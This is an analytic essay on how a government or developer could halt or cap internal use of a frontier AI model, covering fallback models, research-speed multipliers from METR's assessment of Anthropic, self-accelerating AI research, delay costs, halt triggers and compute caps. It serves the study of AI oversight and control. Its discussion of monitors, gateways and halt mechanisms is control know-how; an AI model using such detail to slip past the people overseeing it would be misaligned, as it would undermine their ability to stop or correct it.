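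A one-day exercise is enough to find a build system that cannot merge code without an automated review. It would probably miss a script that runs once a month, and staff who knew the date could save their hardest work for the next day. A longer exercise would show more about whether people could still do the work, but it would cost more, and managers would be tempted to cancel it when a launch was close. An outside evaluator could pick the dates and receive the results.

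The company also needs people who can fix its most important systems by hand. Anthropic has shown that it can move people quickly. According to its August account, it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy starting in April, and paused most new product features. In a halt, it could move a similar number to code review and incident response, but they would be much less useful if they had never seen the systems. They also couldn't ask Claude for help, as the engineers moved in April could.

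Keeping an expert on every part of a codebase that grows this fast would be too expensive. A developer could instead choose a few systems that must keep working, such as the inference gateway, the job scheduler, access control and logging, and require at least two people to know each one well enough to repair it without AI. Even these experts would fall behind if agents kept rewriting the code. Limiting how often agents may change those systems would give the experts time to read each change, but it would delay security improvements.

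Colleagues used to learn some of this from one another. One Anthropic employee said that small requests, such as help with a script, once created "a little mutual awareness" between people, and that asking Claude is faster but creates none. During a halt, staff can use a list of system owners to find whom to call, but that person may know much less about the system than the list suggests.

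## How fast would research continue on older or rival models?

Researchers who lost their newest model would switch to the next best one they could get, so a halt would slow research only by the difference between the two. Anthropic's published results suggest that this difference is often modest, though it was large when Mythos Preview arrived in early 2026.

The research pace multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than it would without it. Suppose the newest model gives a multiplier of 2.0 and its predecessor gives 1.6. In three months with the newest model, researchers would make

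3 × 2.0 = 6.0 months

of unaided progress, meaning what they would have achieved in six months without AI. During a three-month halt, they would use the predecessor and make

3 × 1.6 = 4.8 months

of progress. The halt would remove a fifth of what they would otherwise have done.

Suppose the newest model multiplies the speed of research by 10 and its predecessor multiplies it by 2. A three-month halt on the newest model would then leave 6 months of progress instead of 30, a cut of four-fifths. If the predecessor multiplies the speed by 8, the same halt cuts progress by only a fifth. The proportional cut depends on the ratio between the two models' speeds, however fast research is going, so halting one model reduces progress most just after a large step in capability.

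Halting every model would bring the multiplier down to 1, or lower at first, because engineers would be repairing code they barely knew.

### How much faster is research today?

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that the company was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate of just below a 2x speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x.

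The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR produced after working with the company's staff and internal data for eleven weeks. METR relied partly on Anthropic's capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

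The 1.9 is not quite a research pace multiplier, because some of the increase has causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7,

or 1.4 to 2.4 across the confidence interval. The multiplier compared with having no AI at all would be somewhat higher, since researchers already had some AI help in the earlier period.

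These figures are uncertain for other reasons too. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are only part of research. Outsiders also can't check the work properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up its competitors.

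Anthropic's safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of progress as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already reached that threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that in November, days after METR's assessment, the company still did not treat the threshold as crossed.

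The dispute matters for Anthropic's policy but changes the effect of a halt only a little. Halting every model would cut the pace of research by about 41% if the multiplier is 1.7 and by about 52% if it is 2.1.

### Why staff surveys give higher numbers

The Anthropic researchers who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive were describing their own output. The company itself put the effect on overall progress below 2. One reason for such a gap is that a researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose coding takes half the time in a project and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes

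0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5 ≈ 0.56

of its original time, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer implies a much smaller increase in research speed, though others at METR disagree.

The survey answers may also be too high, as METR suspected when it tested Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. METR had already criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended a larger sample, different framing and more closely spaced answer options. The spacing matters for a halt because respondents limited to widely spaced answers cannot report the difference between 1.6 and 2.0.

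In a randomized trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of today's models. The developers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up, though the Anthropic staff have had much more practice with AI.

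No survey or trial described here compares a developer's newest model with the one before it, the comparison a government would most need. A developer could run such a trial by giving randomly chosen teams only the previous model for a month and comparing their progress with that of other teams.

### How large are the steps between models?

Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of different models.

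| Test | Older model | Newer model | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of past problems at Anthropic | Mythos Preview, 54.8% | Model 2, 62.8% | April to July 2026 |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | Opus 4.5, 51% | Mythos Preview, 64% | November 2025 to April 2026 |
| Speeding up a small training program | Opus 4, about 3 times | Mythos Preview, about 52 times | May 2025 to April 2026 |
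| Anthropic's capability index | Mythos 5, 159.5 | Mythos 5.1, 162.0 | June to September 2026 |
| Completing paid freelance projects | Opus 5.5, about 21% | Fable 5.2, 41.3% | September to November 2026 |

The first test, CoBench, is the closest to daily work inside the company. Anthropic gives the model a snapshot of its code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date and asks it to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

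A newer model does not always do better on CoBench. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, less than Mythos Preview, even though, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic had left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. By this measure, an order that halted only Mythos 5 would not have set researchers back if they could return to Mythos Preview. Halting Model 2 would have set them back, but they would still have diagnosed 548 of 1,000 such problems instead of 628.

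However, CoBench scores do not translate directly into usefulness. Mythos 5.1, the newer model, scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it tended to run shorter investigations.

In the test of next steps, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked the model what to do instead. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the person's suggestion was better. The test favors the model because the person's choice could have been improved in every case. It is still useful for comparing models, and scores rose 13 points in five months.

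The code-speed test shows the largest improvement, but it covers eleven months and several releases. If the improvement had been steady, the speedup would have doubled about every 2.7 months, and a model three months older than Mythos Preview would have made the code about 24 times as fast. That is less than half of Mythos Preview's 52 times, but the practical difference is small. A program that took 100 minutes would take about four minutes with the older model's changes and two with the newer one's. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

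The difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the capability index is within the uncertainty, since Mythos 5.1's 95% interval (158.2 to 169.0) includes Mythos 5's score. The gap is larger on freelance projects, where Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's success rate was about twice that of Opus 5.5. Part of that gap is not due to age, because Fable and Opus are different lines of models. The comparison is still relevant to a halt because Opus 5.5 is one of the models staff could use instead.

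The gap between models also depends on the task. In METR's tests, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up the training of a small language model under a limited budget, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5.1 on similar tasks. On open-ended research and conceptual arguments, Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level. Losing the newest model might therefore considerably slow experiments with a clear score but affect the choice of experiments less.

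The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was exceptionally large. In the spring of 2026, halting Mythos Preview would have sent researchers back to a much weaker model. By September, Anthropic also had Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and halting any one of them would have left researchers with others nearly as good. Anthropic considered the jump a one-time event that did not permanently speed up progress. Mowshowitz thinks this was a defensible reading of the public models, but says it is untenable given the unreleased models in METR's data.

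If the pace keeps rising, large steps may become more common, but a government may have trouble recognizing them in time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Which models could researchers switch to?

A developer's own earlier models are the most convenient fallback, because they already work with the company's tools. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Switching can also be automatic. For example, Anthropic passes Fable 5.1 requests that its safeguards flag to Opus 4.8 on most of its interfaces. Researchers could also recover some of the lost performance by using chips the halt freed to give an older model more attempts at each task.

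These models are also the easiest to restrict, because the same company holds their weights and controls the gateway. A government could add them to the order, but it would have to exempt the older models that Anthropic uses as monitors and code reviewers.

Restricting the halted developer's access to rivals' models would require other companies to cooperate. A government could order the developer not to use those models and order their owners to refuse its requests. The owners would have to recognize the developer's staff even when they used personal accounts or reached the model through a cloud provider. Even a developer that kept its private code from competitors could use a rival's model for work that reveals little, such as writing ordinary tools.

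Competitors have reasons to help enforce a halt. Anthropic's terms already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models. In June, the company added safeguards that made Fable 5 less effective at building pretraining systems, distributed training infrastructure and AI chips. It originally planned to do this without telling users, but later brought these safeguards into line with Fable 5's others. A rival could still use the model for much of its other work, so in a halt such safeguards would slow the work closest to training the next model more than the routine work around it.

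Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are the hardest to restrict because a company can download and run them without asking their makers. A government could forbid the halted developer to run these models, and inspectors inside the company could look for them. But the government could not recall copies already downloaded, and a ban on publishing new open-weight models would work only if it covered Chinese developers. A ban on all AI help would go further, by denying one company's researchers software that everyone else could download.

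How much a developer would lose by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far behind that model is and how fast the multiplier is rising. Suppose it is three months behind the developer's newest model. If the multiplier rises steadily from 1.2 to 2.0 over a year, the open-weight model gives about 1.8 when the newest model gives 2.0. If the multiplier doubles every three months, the open-weight model gives half as much as the newest one. Open-weight models may be further behind an unreleased model such as Model 2 than behind the models on sale.

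During a long halt, the fallback would improve. In the first example, suppose researchers start with a model that gives 1.6 and better ones gradually become available, until the last day's fallback gives 2.0. The average is 1.8, so three months yield

3 × 1.8 = 5.4 months

of unaided progress instead of 4.8. The halt then removes only 0.6 months, half of what it would remove if the fallback stayed the same. Researchers could speed this up by training an open-weight model on their own code, unless the order also restricted training.

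### What would remain from past use?

A halt would lower the multiplier from that day on, but the company would keep the progress the model had already helped it make. Suppose staff use a model that gives 2.0 for 42 days, as long as Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it. Compared with a predecessor that gives 1.6, they gain

42 × (2.0 − 1.6) ≈ 17 days

of unaided progress, and a halt on the 43rd day takes none of it back. A government that wants to prevent this gain has to act before widespread internal use begins.

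Improved code is the most visible gain that would outlast a halt. In April, Claude made roughly 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and stopping Claude would not bring those errors back. Anthropic also credits its newest model with software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed. If an agent has made a training program twice as fast, every later run benefits. The company could in principle remove the model's code, but Claude has written most of the code Anthropic merges and newer code depends on it, so removing it would probably cause more breakdowns than the halt itself.

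A developer can't take back a method once people understand it. In an experiment Anthropic published in April, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Their result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Still, anyone who reads the agents' account can use what worked and avoid what failed.

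Data would be easier to restrict, because it is stored in files that staff can identify if they have recorded where it came from. The company could train a later model on practice problems and worked solutions that the halted model had produced, unless the order prohibited this for as long as the halt lasted. A prohibition would not affect models that had already been trained on the data, and researchers might be using one of those as their fallback.

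## What does delay cost when AI does most AI research?

Delaying a halt lets the developer complete more research before it takes effect, and how much more depends on the pace of research as well as the number of days. If AI made research ten times as fast, a two-week delay would allow as much progress as 140 days of research without AI. AI does not speed research up nearly that much today. But some economists think automated research could accelerate itself, in which case each further day of delay would allow more progress than the last.

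### Noticing, deciding and carrying out

Before a halt takes effect, someone has to notice the danger, someone with authority has to decide how to respond, and staff have to carry out the order.

Noticing a speedup could easily take longest. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. Anthropic's capability index gives quicker but imprecise results. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, and Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress. If the pace doubled, new models would pull ahead of the old trend by only about 1.5 points a month, so it would take three or four months for the gap to reach half the width of that interval. Averaging several models would shorten the wait.

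Deciding can be quick when the question is narrow. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to clear an alarm about a single run before they are expected to pause it. A decision about a whole model would probably take days, and one that bound several countries could take far longer. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that earlier arms-control regimes "took decades to build".

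Carrying out the order should be the shortest part of the delay if the company has prepared. Staff can close the gateway in minutes. If AI makes research 10 times faster, a two-hour wind-down would allow as much progress as 20 hours of research without AI, which is small compared with the weeks it might take to notice a problem.

### How much research fits into a delay?

If the multiplier stays constant, the progress made during a delay is the multiplier times the number of days. At a multiplier of 10, a 14-day delay allows

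14 × 10 = 140 days

of unaided progress. If the multiplier is rising, the later days count for more. When it starts at 10 and doubles every T days, the progress over d days adds up to

10 × (T ÷ ln 2) × (2^(d/T) − 1),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The last column of the table uses T = 30.

| Delay | Multiplier of 1.7 | Multiplier of 10 | Starts at 10, doubles every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 24 days of progress | 140 | about 165 |
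| 60 days | 102 | 600 | about 1,300 |
| 77 days, as long as METR's assessment | 131 | 770 | about 2,130 |

The first multiplier is close to what METR's work implies for Anthropic today. The other inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured a multiplier of 10 at any developer, and no evidence points to a doubling time of 30 days in particular.

Suppose the 60-day delay consists of 40 days to notice, 14 to decide and 6 to carry out the order. Saving a day at any stage brings the halt forward by a day. This removes the last and most productive day, which allows about 40 days of progress in the last column. The company should therefore save time wherever that is easiest, not just in carrying out orders, even though the final six days allow about 224 days of progress in that column.

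These figures overstate what a faster halt would prevent, because researchers would switch to a fallback model. If the fallback gave a multiplier of 2, a 14-day delay at a multiplier of 10 would add

14 × (10 − 2) = 112 days

of progress that an immediate halt would have prevented.

Research done is a better measure of delay than days passed because much of the work that keeps AI safe would not speed up as much as AI research. For example, a regulator who needs 60 days to examine a model would still need 60 days if the developer worked faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of self-accelerating research, argues that faster progress would probably outpace safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to respond. Faster progress would also make each new model a bigger jump from the last, giving people fewer chances to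 learn from models of intermediate power.

### Could automated research accelerate itself?

Suppose AI does all of a developer's research on a fixed number of chips. If the AI researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the chips can run twice as many of them. Progress speeds up if this larger workforce finds another improvement of the same size sooner than the first group did. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the next one will take more work.

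Economists summarize this contest in one number, usually called r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is above 1, the growth of the workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of the problems, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Ignoring duplicated effort, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, for instance, the factor is 0.89, so if the first doubling took 100 days, the second would take 89.

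Davidson and Houlden used this kind of model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), assuming that AI had fully automated AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r alongside estimates by Eth and Davidson, Ho and Whitfill, and Erdil and colleagues. The last column below shows the formula's result for each estimate.

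| Estimate | Evidence | r (range) | Second doubling, if the first takes 100 days (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 89 days (61–283) |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | 1–4 | 59–100 days |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 72 days (62–96) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 87 days (70–129) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 115 days (93–185) |
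| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 96 days (66–233) |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. At Tadepalli's central value, the acceleration would be so slight that a government might hardly notice it for months, while at the top of Davidson and Houlden's range it would be obvious after two or three doublings. Software improvement would also eventually reach a limit. Davidson and Houlden relied on interviews to estimate that limit, and they call their estimates of it especially speculative.

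Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, thinks a single number is incomplete because it implies that enough weak researchers can substitute for one brilliant one. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research each chip supports, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers must cover more and more tasks.

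Capability passes this test easily in Tadepalli's main estimate, with a return of 3.45 where 1 would be enough, but efficiency only just passes. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, research became self-accelerating in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, since the data are noisy and come from a period when people still did most of the research. Tadepalli also finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

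In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the feedback loop another way. Raising a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by one point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. They assume that 15% more research effort produces 15% more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. A one-point improvement therefore leads to another only if it makes research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9%, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration but has been rising.

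That comparison is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how fast research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than they assumed while efficiency still only triples, each unit of effort produces a smaller gain, and the loop is weaker than it appears.

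### What could hold it back?

Ideas do get harder to find. Tadepalli's examples include removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Both brought large gains, but each can be discovered only once. The estimates of r already include this effect, but they assume it will be about as strong in the future as in the past. If a developer had used up most of the remaining improvements, r would fall.

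Experiments are a more serious obstacle. Researchers usually have to test an idea by training an AI model, which takes chips, and the supply of chips doesn't grow with the number of AI researchers. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that experiments need, so the 49% doesn't show whether a chip shortage would stop the acceleration.

The best attempt to measure how far research labor can replace computing power was inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four developers from 2014 to 2024. They found that labor could replace a good deal of computing power in one version of the analysis, but almost none in the version that allows for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can still show what would work at full scale.

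One good reply to the objection is that more efficient algorithms let each experiment use less computing power. Another is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a month, and one in 20 leads to an improvement. If AI researchers chose experiments well enough to raise that to one in five, the same chips would produce four times as many improvements. The chips would still set a limit, though a higher one. Even if every experiment succeeded, better choices alone would raise the number of improvements only twentyfold.

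*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasizes another limit on the pace of progress, the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one model to its successor. In some economic models, capability rises toward infinity by a certain date. The essay shows that this cannot happen unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. If training and testing a successor always took 30 days, a 60-day delay would cover two generations, however large each improvement was. Two large improvements could still be enough to do harm.

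Human judgment may remain a bottleneck even if AI does nearly everything else. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the tasks and AI has unlimited computing power for the rest. In Tadepalli's model, if no amount of other work can make up for the human tasks, research can go at most 10 times as fast as with people alone. If other work can partly make up for them, as in Tadepalli's main estimate, the limit is about 370 times, and nobody knows which limit is closer to the truth.

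This bottleneck seems to be shrinking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next, and Claude has become better at these. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles, AI automates about 60% of the work that still needed people. In that calculation, a task's difficulty depends only on its length. But choosing a research direction may take an expert an hour and still be too hard for a model that can write code for days.

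Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model building much more than others, causing temporary "growth spurts". For example, if the software that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would jump and then slow again. A government that halted a model during a spurt might later conclude that it had overreacted, but one that waited would not know in advance how far the spurt would go.

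In a note on the paper, METR (2026) writes that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems fair. The objections are a good reason not to expect a multiplier that doubles every month, but they are too weak to justify having no plan in case it does.

### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic treats a doubled pace of progress only as an early warning. According to the August risk report that Mowshowitz quotes, the company considers the most acute danger to be a feedback loop that produces something like a 10³- to 10¹⁰-fold "effective scaleup" within a year.

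Those numbers are easier to judge as years of ordinary progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for training has grown four- or fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. If "effective scaleup" means the product of the two, an ordinary year brings an increase of about

4.5 × 3 ≈ 14 times.

AI research mostly speeds up the algorithms, because new chips still have to come from factories. For a thousandfold increase in one year, algorithms would have to improve 1,000 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 220 times, which at the old rate would take

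ln 220 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.9 years.

The top of Anthropic's range would take about 20 years. On these assumptions, the acute danger corresponds to an average multiplier between 5 and 20. The multiplier would be lower if algorithms had been improving faster than threefold a year, as some estimates suggest.

So the pace of research may only have to double or triple to get from the warning to the bottom of the acute range. The warning is useful only if somebody also measures how quickly the multiplier is changing. If it were doubling every 30 days, it would go from 2 to 5 in about 40 days, less time than METR's assessment took. If it were doubling every two years, there would be more than two and a half years to investigate.

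Anthropic expects the loop to grow stronger. Its co-founder Jack Clark sees a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, Anthropic wrote that AI designing its own successors was "not inevitable" but could come before most institutions were ready. Full automation would not guarantee acceleration, since the work could still run into diminishing returns. But a dangerous acceleration could also start earlier, so a company that watched only for full automation could notice too late.

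Some researchers doubt the warning altogether. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says the growth in AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful rather than "a great leap". The magazine notes that Anthropic issued its warning days after filing to go public. The amount of AI-written code was indeed weak evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's October assessment has since made a much better case, though it did not show that the acceleration will sustain itself.

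### False alarms and late halts

Suppose a test suggests that the newest model has started a dangerous acceleration, and checking the result will take 14 days. The developer could stop using the model before the check begins or keep using it during the check.

With a multiplier of 10 and a fallback that gives 2, the two choices differ by 112 days of progress. If the alarm is right, continuing allows 112 days of progress that nobody can take back. If the alarm is false, halting loses the same 112 days, but researchers can make up that much in

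112 ÷ 10 ≈ 11 days

once they have the model again. A mistaken halt would therefore leave research about 11 days behind schedule. The faster research goes, the larger the cost of being late becomes compared with the cost of being wrong.

How likely the alarm is to be right matters as well. If the probability is p and the multiplier is m, halting first is the better choice when a day of dangerous progress does more than

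(1 − p) ÷ (p × m)

times as much harm as a day's postponement of useful research. With a 10% chance that the alarm is right, this comes to 0.9 at a multiplier of 10 and 5.3 at a multiplier of 1.7. Today, then, the developer would need to think dangerous progress more than five times as bad as postponement before halting on such weak evidence. At a multiplier of 10, it would need to think them only about equally bad.

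This calculation leaves out several harms that a mistaken halt could cause. The company might lose its best monitors and code reviewers. Its rivals would keep working, and one that was less than 11 days behind could take the lead. That would make the world less safe if the rival was also less careful. If a government repeatedly halted models for no good reason, people might not believe it when the danger was real.

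The calculation also treats every day of dangerous progress as equally harmful, though the first 100 days' worth might do no harm and the next ten a great deal, if they produced a model that staff could not control. A developer that knew it was far from that point could safely wait, but researchers cannot yet say where that point is.

Waiting for evidence makes most sense when the multiplier is low and steady, a decisive test is only days away, and halting would disable important safeguards. Acting early makes more sense when the multiplier is high or rising, when the test would take weeks, or when a good fallback would limit the harm from a mistaken halt. Most of these considerations currently favor waiting, provided someone is collecting the evidence.

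### What could people decide in advance?

The decision to halt is the easiest step to shorten. In the 60-day example with a rising multiplier, deciding in one day instead of 14 would reduce the progress made before the halt from about 1,300 days' worth to 850. To decide that quickly, officials and the company would have to agree beforehand on what result triggers a halt, who can order it, which models it covers, and what evidence would end it.

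They would also have to set the trigger well below the level they want to avoid. If the multiplier doubles every 30 days and the whole response takes 60 days, the multiplier will be four times as high when the halt takes effect as it was at the trigger. To stop by the time it reached 10, they would have to start responding at 2.5. A company that could complete its response in 14 days could wait until about 7.

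A low trigger produces more false alarms. A monthly test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would give at least one in a year with a probability of

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

If a halt also required a positive result from a second, independent test with the same error rate, the probability would fall to about 3%. But if each test caught 80% of real accelerations, requiring both would catch only 64%. It might be better to let one positive result trigger something mild, such as barring the model from work on its successor, and to require two for a full halt. If the order expired automatically unless officials renewed it, a mistaken halt would do less harm.

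*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists other rules a company or legislature could adopt beforehand, including a speed limit on monthly gains in capability and compulsory pauses when models reach certain levels. A fixed waiting period before a new model is allowed to help with research would work similarly. These rules take effect without anyone having to prove that an acceleration has begun, so they also save the time it would take to notice one. However, they slow research even when nothing is wrong.

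Any trigger needs data that outsiders mostly lack. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The data on efficiency would be especially valuable, because efficiency is the main source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model.

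Companies may not keep to a trigger once they reach it. Mowshowitz expects that if a frontier developer crossed one of its thresholds in a way that seemed harmless, it would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. Sometimes that would be the right decision, since a threshold set a year earlier can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But the company would be deciding when it had the most to lose from halting. An outside evaluator with access to the company's data could decide whether the threshold had been crossed, and the company could then only argue for a different threshold next time.

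## Could internal inference be capped instead?

A cap would let a developer keep using its model internally, but only up to a set amount of computing power. Monitoring and safety research could continue, so a cap would be less disruptive than a full stop. But because additional computing power brings diminishing returns, the cap would have to be very low to slow research much. Officials would also have to keep lowering it as the developer got more work out of each chip.

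### What should the cap count?

| Unit | Why it can mislead | How a developer could do more work under the same cap |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | Some chips are much faster than others | Replace old chips with new ones |
| Operations | Some models need far fewer operations per token | Run a model with fewer active parameters |
| Tokens | A token from a better model is worth more | Run the strongest model, however many chips it needs |
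| Share of the company's computing power | The total keeps growing | Add chips for customers, or leave new chips idle |

Accelerator-hours are the easiest unit to record because the job scheduler already logs them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose converting hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishing the conversion ratios. But one ratio will not suit every kind of work. Suppose a new chip performs twice as many operations a second as an H100 but reads its memory four times as fast. Generating text depends heavily on memory speed, so the new chip might run nearly four times as many instances. If the cap counted it as two H100s, the developer could almost double its instances without using more of its allowance. The ratio should therefore come from a test of inference speed.

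A cap on operations would favor small models. A model with 40 billion active parameters needs a fifth as many operations per token as one with 200 billion, so a developer that switched to the smaller model could run five times as many instances under the same cap. A cap on tokens would favor large models, because a token from the largest model would count the same as one from the smallest. A token cap would also have to count the text a model reads, since an agent may read a whole codebase to change a few lines.

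Setting the cap as a share of a company's computing power is convenient because the same percentage can apply to companies of different sizes. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so a 15% cap would allow it to use 261,000, more than the 190,000 H100s in the earlier example of a very large training run. If OpenAI doubled its number of chips, it could double its internal use without exceeding the cap.

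Dean and Larsen, who work with the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, would cap all "capabilities" research, meaning experiments, training, data generation and the internal inference that supports them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this work and 19% for serving customers. Under the version of the plan they illustrate, capabilities research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%. A cap on internal inference alone would leave the developer free to use the spare chips for training.

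### How much would a cap slow research?

Suppose the AI contribution to research, meaning the extra progress beyond what people would make without AI, grows as the number of instances to the power 0.4. If a cap removes 90% of the instances, the contribution falls to

0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.40

of its former level. With a research pace multiplier of 2.0, the AI contribution is 1.0, so the cap would reduce it to 0.4 and the multiplier to 1.4. Research would slow by 30%, while stopping all AI help would slow it by 50%.

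The exponent measures how quickly returns diminish. Doubling the instances would double their contribution if the exponent were 1, but would add only about 32% if it were 0.4. Returns diminish partly because many instances of one model are likely to have similar ideas, and because they compete for the same chips to test them. A developer under a cap would also give up its least useful work first.

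The figure of 0.4 is illustrative. Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

The 0.55 applies to human and AI labor together, so it is only a rough guide to the exponent for instances, but it is still useful for comparison.

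| Instances left | AI contribution left, exponent 0.4 | AI contribution left, exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 68% |
| 10% | 40% | 28% |
| 1% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 10% | 4% |

At an exponent of 0.4, a cap would have to remove 99.7% of the instances to remove 90% of the AI contribution. A cap that strict would be close to a full stop, but it would still need all the systems for measuring permitted use.

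Greenblatt's formula also suggests why Dean and Larsen want to cap experiments too. Their example reduces the computing power for capabilities research to about 30% of its former level. If labor stayed the same, progress would fall to

0.3^0.45 ≈ 58%

of its former pace. If labor also fell to 30%, progress would fall to 30%. The true result would probably be somewhere between, because the company would lose many of its AI researchers but none of its people.

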